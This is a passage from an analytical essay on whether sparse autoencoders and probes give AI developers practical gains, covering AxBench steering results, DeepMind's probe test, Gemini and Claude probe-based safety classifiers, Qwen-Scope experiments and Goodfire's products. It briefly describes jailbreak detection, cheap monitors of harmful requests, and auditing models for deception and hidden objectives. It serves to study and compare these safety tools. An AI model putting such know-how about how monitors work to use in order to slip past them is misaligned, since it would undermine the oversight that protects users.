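To find output features, they multiply a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for possible next tokens. This gives the 20 tokens the feature should promote. They then strengthen the feature while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether any of those tokens becomes likely. The test requires one run of the model per feature and no labelled examples.

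They repeated the AxBench steering task with the same concepts, scoring method and layers of Gemma-2-9B. They sampled new instructions because Wu and colleagues had not released theirs.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
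| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original AxBench scores. But their own rerun without feature selection had already scored well above those, and selection improved on the rerun by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the new instructions or an unstable judge may explain the rerun's higher scores.

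The selected features' average also leaves out every concept whose feature fails the test, whereas prompting has to handle all of them, and prompting still scored about twice as high. In a separate experiment, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. A company that wanted to steer towards a concept whose feature fails would have to use another method.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attributed the poor results of SAE steering to the features' labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active in posts with a given tag. After filtering out unreliable matches, they kept the best 50 feature-tag pairs and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, SAE steering then matched the score AxBench had reported for LoRA.

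They used AxBench's scoring on the same 9-billion-parameter model, but with their own concepts and different layers. Prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels than on Neuronpedia's, and remained ahead. Their method needs labelled data, and a developer with thousands of tagged posts could use them to fine-tune the model instead.

A few newer steering methods are harder to compare with these. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) is mainly useful for explaining another fault in the usual procedure. An SAE often splits one concept among several features, and taking only those with the highest statistical scores leaves out others that steer about as well. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses AxBench's scoring to test whether a model can write at six levels of a scale for educational tasks,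 from remembering facts to creating something new. Its method, which adjusts sparse features, scored highest on five of the six levels. At one level it reached 0.950, against 0.752 for a standard steering vector. These scores don't measure how the method ranks on AxBench's own concepts.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a steering method that mimics the effect of a prompt and tests it on AxBench at layer 20 of both Gemma models. Its instruction-following experiments also combine steering with a prompt. That comparison is more useful to a company, which can use both and needs to know whether steering adds anything to a good prompt.

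### What losing to a prompt means for a rival

Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow prompts. That matters to a researcher who wants to know how well an SAE captures a model's concepts. But a competing developer has already trained its models this way, so it would gain from SAE steering only where steering works better than a prompt or improves results when combined with one.

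Wu and colleagues compared methods concept by concept on AxBench, and prompting had a 94.5% win rate against SAEs, counting a tie as half a win. At the later layer of the larger model, the rate was 99.1%. Better features would narrow the gap, but a company would still have to train SAEs for its own model, find a suitable feature for each concept and tune the steering strength. Steering too strongly also makes the model worse at following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled" damage to the model and therefore consider it less useful in production.

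The result applies when someone knows which concept they want in a model's answer, can describe it in words, and is using a model that understands instructions. Both Gemma models are small. Prompts would probably work even better on larger models, but nobody has run AxBench on the largest commercial models with SAEs trained for them. AxBench also doesn't compare how much computation the methods need. A prompt adds tokens that the model has to process with every request, which steering avoids.

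AxBench's steering scores are no evidence about whether SAEs would help with useful jobs that can't start with a prompt. A developer that doesn't know why its model is failing has no concept to name in a prompt. A model still in its first stage of training doesn't yet follow instructions well, so a developer that wants to influence what it learns has to change the data or the training procedure. The Qwen team has experimented with SAEs for such purposes in Qwen-Scope. A company may also want to check every request for some property without paying for a second language model to read it.

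### Google DeepMind's test on unfamiliar data

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether they were worth it. In a post published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with hard problems, they should already be able to do something useful that existing methods couldn't. The team looked for a task that other people cared about and where it expected SAEs to have an advantage.

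They chose to detect requests for help with something harmful. A linear probe is the obvious method, but it can learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples that may be absent from new kinds of text. The team expected a probe built from a few SAE features to pick out the relevant concepts and ignore those differences, and therefore to lose less accuracy on unfamiliar data.

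They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 examples, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They then tested the probes on new examples of the same kind and on 3,850 examples from other collections, with wording absent from the training data. The second set contained harmful requests that looked harmless and harmless ones that looked harmful.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, on the same scale as AxBench's detection task. No single SAE feature could separate the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

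To check whether the SAE had discarded necessary information, the researchers trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, the probe trained on reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The SAE had evidently failed to reconstruct some of the information the probe needed.

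Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the problem came from the SAEs themselves. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of features for it. But the linear probe still found a good direction, and the team regarded the result as evidence against SAEs as a practical tool.

They decided to give basic SAE research lower priority. They wrote that their own experiment would not have been enough to change their minds, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results, including those on steering in AxBench. They suspected that the field as a whole had invested too much in SAEs, though they still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating strange failures in models.

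Kantamneni and colleagues had tested SAE probes on a broader range of datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they report that SAE probes sometimes outperformed ordinary probes on a single dataset, but that adding them to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall being fooled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a stronger baseline.

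*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, suggests one reason for these failures. It used artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The percentage recovered may be different for a real model, whose true features are unknown, but a developer can't judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations.

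Google DeepMind's decision is useful evidence because the company had some of the leading specialists and could have used SAEs on its own commercial models. But the decision doesn't show that SAEs can't improve a model, because the team judged them mainly on a safety task and its post describes no attempt to use them to make Gemini more capable.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

AxBench and the Google DeepMind test both began with a concept that the researchers had chosen. The strongest defence of SAEs is that these are the wrong tests. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes between acting on a known concept and discovering an unknown one. It accepts that SAEs may do worse than simpler methods when the concept is known, but argues that they are promising for discovery tasks, such as finding unexpected causes of bias in a model or new predictors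 of a patient's health.

The Google DeepMind team accidentally found a flaw in its training data while using an SAE. One of the best SAE features for telling harmful examples from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe trained on this data could have scored well by detecting question marks, so the team cleaned the data before running the comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, which means its near-perfect score depended partly on an SAE.

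Finding faults in training data may be a more valuable use of SAEs for a rival than steering. As Smith and colleagues point out, a developer doesn't need SAEs for the model it wants to improve, because the fault is in the data. It can run its training examples through a small public model that already has SAEs, look for features that differ suspiciously between groups, and fix the problem before training a larger model. This avoids the difficulty of transferring an SAE from one model to another.

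Using SAEs to find faults in datasets also needs to be compared with a strong baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found such faults with SAEs, then found that simpler methods could produce similar results. For example, a researcher can run an ordinary linear probe over a large body of text and read the highest-scoring passages. If they are all questions, the researcher has found the same fault without an SAE. Smith and colleagues thought they could plausibly have found their own problem in a similar way with more time, but they were not sure they would have noticed it.

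The evidence for and against SAEs as tools for discovery is weaker, because it is hard to build a benchmark for concepts that nobody knows, and a striking discovery doesn't show how long another method would have taken to make it. SAEs might save a developer some days of searching through its data, a modest gain that AxBench could not have detected.

### Probes in production

The Google DeepMind team was surprised by how well the linear probe worked, and expected developers to find many practical uses for probes as monitors that need little compute. Several team members then helped develop probes for Gemini, Google's main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the successful deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

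A developer can also ask a second language model to read and classify each request, but this may double the cost of answering if the second model is as large as the first. A probe costs far less because it only performs a small calculation on activations that Gemini already computes. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

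They got better results by combining the two, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to the language model. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so if it passes on 2% of requests, the pair costs about one-fiftieth as much as sending every request to the language model. One combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about that much and made fewer errors than Flash alone, although the uncertainty in the error rates was large.

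Anthropic has developed a similar system for Claude. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model, with almost no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system in which a probe first checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a language-model classifier.

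The complete system cost less than one-fortieth as much as a single language-model classifier that read everything, but probes were responsible for only part of that saving. An earlier version used a small language model to check everything and a larger one to check what the small one flagged. It cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, partly because of newer models and other engineering. The version with probes cut the remaining cost by a factor of 8.

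The costs of the earlier version show where most of the second saving came from. The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the large one and read everything, while the large one read about 10%. If the large one costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the small classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%. Replacing it with a nearly free probe would cut the cost by a factor of more than four. The rest of the saving presumably came from changes to the second stage and from sending it fewer exchanges.

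Anthropic's previous system added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the figure for the new system at about 1%. In a trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the old one. Customers notice needless refusals, so a company that copied the new system could offer a cheaper and less annoying product, even though the underlying model would be no more capable.

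There is some evidence that Google DeepMind used Anthropic's published work. Kramár and colleagues included a type of probe proposed by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, with the same setting, among the baselines for their own designs. They also cite Anthropic's earlier work on passing uncertain cases to a larger classifier. Google DeepMind could probably have built its system without this work, since linear probes date from at least 2016 and Kramár and colleagues trace the two-stage arrangement back to 2001. The published details are still useful to a company that wants to build such a system. Google DeepMind's paper describes probes that learn from short texts and remain accurate on long ones, while training directly on long texts cost it more than ten times as much for similar results.

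## Qwen-Scope: sparse autoencoders used to develop models

Prompting beats SAEs at steering when someone can describe the wanted concept in words. A developer training a model has other problems, such as a fault that spoils one answer in a hundred or an unnoticed gap in the training data. Alibaba's Qwen team tried SAEs on such problems and described the results in *Qwen-Scope*, which it released with the SAEs in spring 2026. *Qwen-Scope* is probably the clearest public example of a company trying to improve its own models with an interpretability method that its competitors had advanced.

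### What the Qwen team took from others

The team trained SAEs for seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, ranging from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. It trained two versions for every layer, 544 SAEs in total. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data.

The Qwen team credits its method to earlier public work. For SAEs in general, it cites two papers from 2023, one by Anthropic and one by Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors working outside the large AI companies. Training an SAE often leaves many "dead" features that never become active. To revive them, the team added a second term to the loss, taken from a 2024 OpenAI paper, with a weight of 1/32, and ended up with almost no dead features. It also discarded extremely large activations, which make training unstable, a practice it took from a public software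 library by Samuel Marks and colleagues. In the two Qwen3 models where these activations were most common, they occurred mainly at the first token of a text, so they are presumably the massive activations that accompany attention sinks.

The safety experiment also drew on an idea from Anthropic, whose researchers had argued in 2025 that a model has a concept of harmful content before it learns to refuse, and that later training only connects the concept to refusal. The Qwen team reasoned that SAE features could show which of these concepts the training data had not connected to refusal.

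Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (2024), hoping to make safety research easier. A year later, researchers at Alibaba used these SAEs to test a new fine-tuning method on Gemma. They trained their own SAEs for Qwen because Google's would not have worked with it.

No single company could have prevented this by not publishing, because Cunningham's group published at about the same time as Anthropic, and anyone could have built on the group's paper. But the companies' publications probably saved the Qwen team the trial and error of getting SAEs to train well on large models.

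### Steering away from Chinese

Models trained on many languages sometimes switch to the wrong one. Users of Qwen and DeepSeek models have complained of Chinese words in English answers. The Qwen team took one such answer, ranked the SAE features by how strongly they responded to it, and found a feature for Chinese near the top. When they suppressed this feature, the model gave the same kind of answer entirely in English. In a second example, they strengthened a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style.

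The team chose these two examples and gives no success rate. They could have prompted the model for the classical style instead, and AxBench suggests that would have worked at least as well. The first example is more useful because the SAE helped find the cause of a fault.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, had already studied this fault in five models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. They found that the Chinese feature became stronger over the last few tokens before a model switched to Chinese. Subtracting the feature from the activation just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting a feature for English had little effect. Several of these researchers, including Deng, later worked on Qwen-Scope.

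In that experiment, the researchers knew where each switch would occur because they had already collected the faulty answers. A company steering a live product would not know this. Deng and colleagues also had to subtract a lot of the feature, and they thought changes that large, or changes to several layers, could damage the model's other abilities, so they decided to change the model's weights instead.

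### Fine-tuning with a penalty on features

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model good answers and makes them more likely. It never tells the model that switching to Chinese is wrong. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that does. First they ranked the features of each layer by their average strength on Chinese text minus their average strength on text in other languages, a method from their earlier paper *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They kept the top two features in each of the last two layers. Then they fine-tuned the model with the loss

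total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

penalty = average over non-Chinese text of Σ max(0, f − a)

Here f is a feature's value before the SAE replaces negative numbers with zero, a is the average of that value in the language of the text, and the sum runs over the chosen features. Suppose the Chinese feature averages −1 on Thai text. A Thai token where its value is 2 adds 2 − (−1) = 3 to the penalty, and one where its value is −1.5 adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the feature down only where it is above its average for the language. If a were set to zero, values between −1 and 0 would add nothing, even though they are also above the Thai average. When Deng and colleagues tried this on the smaller Qwen model, the rate of switching to Chinese was 0.49%, compared with 0.22% when they used averages.

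The SAE is needed only during training. The finished model runs at its normal speed, with no steering.

They compared the method, which they call SASFT, with two alternatives that do not use SAEs. One was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method from DeepSeek in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. They scored each answer by the percentage of its words in the right language. The other alternative penalised the probability of every token in the unwanted language, which requires only a list of those tokens.

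SASFT clearly worked best on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the larger of two training sets, about 210,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning produced unwanted Chinese in 0.81% of answers, GRPO in 0.66%, the token penalty in 0.53% and SASFT in 0.22%. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were less impressive. The next table gives the percentage of answers with an unwanted language switch, the change the researchers reported for GRPO, and the change calculated from their rates.

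| Switch to, and training set | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRPO | Token penalty | SASFT | GRPO, printed change | GRPO, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 210,000 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | −14% | −27% |
| Russian, 210,000 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −40% | −44% |
| Korean, 210,000 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 | −27% | −49% |
| Chinese, 110,000 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −26% | −19% |
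| Russian, 110,000 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −65% | −65% |
| Korean, 110,000 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −20% | −52% |

Rounding can explain the difference in the second row, but not the 14%, the two Korean figures or the 26%. Either the rates or the percentages are wrong, and the same errors appear in both *SASFT* and *Qwen-Scope*. Three of these four percentages make GRPO look worse than its rates do. These errors don't affect the comparison with the token penalty, where the rates and percentages agree.

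Deng and colleagues measured each model's Chinese rate on 27,568 answers. On the larger model, SASFT's rate of 0.66% is about 182 answers and the token penalty's 0.70% is about 193. Chance could easily produce a difference of about 11 answers. SASFT's lead for Korean, 0.07% against 0.22%, is much more convincing.

Across all five models, SASFT cut switching by more than half in 23 of 30 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, but in only 13 of 30 comparisons with the best alternative in each case. GRPO scored better than SASFT in two cases, the Russian test in the fifth row of the table (by about three answers) and a Korean test on Meta's Llama model. The claim in *Qwen-Scope* that SASFT consistently outperforms every baseline is therefore too strong. The alternatives may also have had less tuning, since Deng and colleagues describe a search for the best λ for SASFT but no similar search for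 the strength of the token penalty.

The effects on other abilities were mixed. On a multilingual programming test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.4 points higher after SASFT than after ordinary fine-tuning, but it scored 2.1 points lower on general knowledge and 2.9 lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The smaller model scored 2.1 points lower on mathematics and 0.9 higher on general knowledge. Most differences were smaller than these, and some are probably noise.

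This is still the best-supported of the Qwen team's results. Deng and colleagues tested models from three developers, released their code and data, and had their paper accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. But the largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters, and for Chinese on Qwen models, the advantage over simpler methods almost disappeared as model size increased.

### Reinforcement learning with deliberately bad answers

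Language models occasionally get stuck and repeat the same passage until they run out of space. Reinforcement learning ought to cure this, because a looping answer earns a poor score. The trouble is that loops are rare. Suppose a model gets stuck in one answer out of 1,000 and training compares eight answers to each question. The chance that a group of eight contains a loop is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.008

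or about one group in 125. In the other 124, the model learns nothing about looping.

The Qwen team first hoped to use steering for the opposite purpose, to produce better answers than the model would normally write and train it on them. This failed because steering was not enough to make the model solve problems that require several exact steps. Steering also made the text less fluent, so the model might have learned bad habits from these examples.

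The failure is informative because a method for producing correct reasoning on demand would have been a much larger capability gain than anything else in *Qwen-Scope*. The team concluded that bad behaviour is easier to induce than good behaviour. It also noted that awkward wording does no harm in an answer the model is supposed to avoid.

So the researchers reversed the plan and induced repetition during training. To find features linked to looping, they took tokens that recurred in a loop and compared the features at each token's first and last occurrence. Strengthening these features made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in answers prone to it. In each group of training answers, the model wrote all but one normally, and the researchers steered the last one towards repetition. With eight answers in a group, a loop would appear in nearly every group instead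 of one in 125. The rest of the procedure was DAPO, a published reinforcement-learning method similar to GRPO.

The SASFT penalty would have been unsuitable here because the same features were also active when the model repeated something for a good reason, such as copying out the options in a multiple-choice question. Penalizing them might have made the model worse at this kind of repetition.

The team measured how often the models looped on about 10,000 prompts kept out of training. With the steered answers, looping fell sharply early in training and kept falling to a very low level in all three models tested, the largest with 30 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced looping only slightly.

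Of the six benchmarks the team used, MGSM and IFEval showed the clearest pattern. MGSM consists of school mathematics problems in several languages, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Model | MGSM before | Ordinary RL | With steered answers | IFEval before | Ordinary RL | With steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 46.8 | 46.5 | 52.4 | 42.3 | 40.1 | 40.4 |
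| 8 billion | 70.1 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
| 30 billion | 76.6 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 71.3 |

MGSM scores rose in all three models, by more than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and IFEval scores fell in all three. MGSM scores may have risen because the models got stuck in fewer loops, which prevent them from reaching an answer, but the team does not test this. Across all six benchmarks and three models, the version with steered answers scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning in ten comparisons, lower in seven and the same in one. The Qwen team says the method does not uniformly improve general ability.

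A more serious gap is that the team compared its method only with training that had no added loops. Anyone can produce a looping answer without an SAE, by having a program repeat a paragraph and adding the result to the group. Steered loops may be more natural and therefore train the model better, but the experiment didn't test this. It shows that adding bad examples helps, but it doesn't show that a developer needs interpretability to make them.

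### Finding gaps in safety data

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples, and unusual requests are the hardest ones to collect. The Qwen team used an SAE from layer 30 of Qwen3-8B to look for types of request that its examples had missed. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run an existing set of safety examples through the model and record which features become active.
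2. Have a language model read a description of each feature and judge whether it matters for safety. The features that matter but were never active are the gaps.
3. For each gap, have a language model write a direct request on the subject, disguised versions of the same request, and a suitable reply, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and a normal answer if it isn't.
4. Run the new requests through the model and keep only those that activate the intended feature.

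The resulting examples activated 99.74% of the target features, but this is weak evidence of success because the fourth step discards examples that fail. For a stronger test, Qwen-Scope fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different mixtures and measured how it behaved. In the next table, "existing" examples come from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Every mixture also included 50,000 general examples.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
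|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75 |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75 |
| 40,000 existing | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25 |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75 |
| 200,000 existing | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50 |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00 |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 aimed at features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75 |

Alibaba Cloud advertises this as making training data about 15 times as efficient, which matches the ratio of 120,000 examples to 8,000. That ratio depends on a convenient choice of comparison, because accuracy did not rise steadily with the amount of data, and 40,000 existing examples did worse than 8,000. The count of 8,000 excludes any generated examples that the fourth step discarded, and the ratio does not account for the compute used to train the SAE.

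Safety accuracy is 100 minus the average of the two error rates, so for the last row it is 100 − (24 + 20.5)/2 = 77.75. Compared with random synthetic data, the targeted examples made the model answer slightly more harmful requests, so the whole improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless ones. A company would value that, but a reader couldn't tell from the term "safety accuracy" that this was the gain.

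Every error rate in the table is a multiple of half a percentage point, as it would be in a test with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. If the test was that size, the drop in needless refusals from 36% to 20.5% is about 31 requests, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in harmful answers from 20% to 24% would be eight requests, which could be due to chance.

The targeted data also gave better results than the random data on instruction following (53.2 against 49.0) and school mathematics (77.0 against 74.5), but the mixture with 120,000 existing examples scored higher still on the mathematics test, at 82.6.

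The comparison again lacks a stronger baseline. Developers could ask a language model to read the existing examples, list the kinds of request they leave out and write examples of those, without looking inside Qwen. The random synthetic data was not aimed at gaps in this way. The team may be right that features reveal gaps a reader would overlook, but its comparison can't separate the benefit of using an SAE from the benefit of targeting gaps by any method.

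The experiment depended on competitors' language models as well as their interpretability research. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the requests and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the replies, following the method used for the WildJailbreak collection. When the team used Google's Gemini 3 Flash instead, the results were similar.

### Sorting text and choosing tests

The other two uses concern the routine work around training. In the first, the team used SAE features to detect toxic text in 13 languages. For each language, it took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples and found the features that were active much more often on the toxic ones. It then labelled a new text toxic if any of a few chosen features became active anywhere in it. On English text, the best layers achieved an F1 score above 0.90. F1 combines the percentage of flagged texts that are toxic with the percentage of toxic texts that get flagged.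 Using a tenth of the examples preserved about 99% of that performance.

Features found in English also worked fairly well for Russian and French, but worse for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The team presents the method as a way to avoid training a classifier, but gives no score for a linear probe, which takes very little training. In Google DeepMind's earlier test on harmful requests, a linear probe beat the SAE on unfamiliar text.

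The last use is about benchmarks. A developer tests many versions of a model while training it, and would save computing if it could skip tests that add nothing. The Qwen team runs each question of a benchmark through one model and records the features active at the last token. If a few questions already activate most of the features that the whole benchmark does, the remaining questions are probably redundant. The score it uses is

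redundancy = average coverage × (number of questions / number of features)

where coverage is the fraction of the benchmark's features that a random part of it activates, averaged over parts of every size. Take two benchmarks with 1,000 questions each and an average coverage of 0.5. If the first activates 1,000 features in total and the second 2,000, their scores are 0.5 and 0.25, so the second tests a wider range of things for its size.

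To check the score, the team tested 26 versions of a model on 17 benchmarks and measured how small a random subset of each benchmark could be while still ranking the versions in nearly the same order. The score agreed well with this measurement, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Benchmark size may explain some of the agreement, since a large benchmark tends to have more questions to spare and the score's formula multiplies by the number of questions. The team points to exceptions, such as SuperGPQA, which has 26,529 questions but low redundancy. The team does not report how well the number of questions alone would have matched the measurement.

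Developers can also use features to check whether two benchmarks overlap. About 63% of the features that GSM8K activates are also active on MATH, a harder collection of mathematics problems, but only 10% of MATH's features are active on GSM8K. The team says a developer that uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K, which seems too confident because about 37% of GSM8K's features are not active on MATH. Overlap is still a reasonable guide. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, it had a correlation of 0.68 with how similarly the two benchmarks scored models, or 0.76 after the team corrected for general ability.

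### What Alibaba gained

All these gains make the models more reliable or cheaper to develop. The models switch languages less, loop less, refuse fewer harmless requests and need fewer examples to learn this, but apart from the unexplained rise in MGSM, they are not noticeably better at solving problems. Alibaba's own researchers measured the gains, mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The exception is the repetition result, which held at 30 billion.

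*Qwen-Scope* does not state that Alibaba used any of these methods to train a flagship model. Alibaba Cloud describes interpretability only as potentially one of the "core engines driving model evolution". The company may use the methods without announcing it, and the team would have had little reason to study language switching and loops if these problems didn't affect its products. But the public evidence shows only experiments with these methods, whereas Alibaba has named the released models that use gated attention.

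The Qwen team also did not test many of the uses that the researchers it drew on had wanted SAEs for. It lists monitoring models for deception and auditing them for hidden objectives as directions for future research, citing Anthropic's work on auditing. Its safety experiment is about refusals. The tested uses most involved in training were fixes for problems in a product.

### Other work on training with SAEs

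Outside researchers have examined the Qwen team's SAEs, which is easier than repeating its training experiments. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests how well six of them reconstruct the activations of Qwen3-8B. It also notes that the team did not specify the threshold above which it discarded activations, so nobody else can reproduce that step exactly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a separate set of SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The researchers trained these SAEs on public text because Alibaba's training data is private, and chose the instruction-tuned models because they are closer to what people use. Only one of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* is instruction-tuned.

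Others have developed similar uses independently. *Less is Enough* (2026) appeared about two months before *Qwen-Scope* and also used SAE features to decide what synthetic data to write. The Qwen team cites it for the idea that such data should target concepts a model has learned but does not reliably apply.

*SAEPO* (2026) returns to teaching a model to reason correctly, the problem on which the Qwen team's first attempt failed. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program sorts them into correct and incorrect ones. For each token, the method compares the active SAE features with those in the other answers to the same question. Tokens whose features resemble those in the correct answers more than those in the incorrect ones receive extra credit, in addition to the usual reward for a correct result. This avoids the problem of unnatural text because the model learns only from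 answers it wrote without steering.

SAEs can also be used to select existing data. *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (2026) trains LLaVA, a model that handles images and text, on 5% to 15% of a dataset, chosen partly to cover many SAE features. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) selected 100 examples for each model they fine-tuned. Their method performed about as well as two existing selection methods, and the best of the three differed between the two settings. Qwen3-8B got a combined score 1.6 points higher when fine-tuned on the 100 examples than on the full dataset, but the full dataset gave better results on standard benchmarks, which make up half of that score.

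Like the search for faults in training data, Swift and Psounis's method doesn't need an SAE for the model being trained, so a competitor could use Alibaba's free SAEs to choose data for its own model. The method was only about as good as existing selection methods, so it would give the competitor another option but not a clear advantage.

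## Goodfire and the sale of interpretability as a product

Alibaba developed its SAEs for its own models, whereas Goodfire, a company founded in 2024, builds interpretability tools for others, including AI developers that compete with one another. It first offered feature steering, which it has since withdrawn. In 2026 it turned to training, using probes to teach a model to make fewer false claims.

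### Feature steering from demonstration to product

The public probably first encountered feature steering in May 2024, through a version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Anthropic had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that became active in response to text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. It strengthened this feature and let anyone talk to the modified model. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the model suggesting spending $10 on the bridge's toll and writing a love story about a car that longed to cross it. Willison (2024) noted that the model was no longer available about 24 hours after its release.

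Anthropic presented the chatbot as a research demonstration and never sold it. In October 2024, it published *Evaluating feature steering*, a case study on whether steering could reduce social biases.

Goodfire tried to turn steering into a product. In December 2024 it launched Ember, an interface that let programmers steer two of Meta's public models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, without training their own SAEs. Customers could describe the behaviour they wanted in a short prompt, and a function called Auto Steer chose the features and their strengths. Ember could also detect a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules, and strengthen a refusal feature only then. Goodfire said its early users included the Japanese internet company Rakuten, as well as Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which test AI systems.

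Goodfire argued in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that working with features could be much more powerful than prompting or fine-tuning alone. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an informal study on LessWrong, tested Auto Steer on both Llama models with ten steering goals and 30 prompts for each. Prompting was about the best method overall. Auto Steer alone changed the models' behaviour less and made their answers less coherent, though it did better when combined with a prompt. This agrees with the AxBench results.

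Goodfire deprecated Ember's interface in February 2026, and its notice gives no reason. The SAEs behind it are still available, because Goodfire had released them openly in January 2025. Neuronpedia hosts the one for the larger Llama model and lets users steer with it. A company that builds on that model can still use Goodfire's work for free. Both of these offerings have ended, and it is unclear whether any large developer now sells feature steering.

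### Using probes to score a model's answers

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model writes in training. A simple program can often check answers in mathematics or programming, but a two-page biography may contain dozens of claims, and checking them takes a person or a language model with web search. Doing this for every training answer would be slow and expensive.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tried to replace most of this checking with probes. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a public Google model with 12 billion parameters.

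They took about 20,000 questions from Longfact++, a collection of prompts for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma answered each question four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, then picked out about 5 million checkable claims and looked them up on the web. It classified 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, and lacked enough information to judge the rest. The average answer had 65 claims, about 15 of them unsupported.

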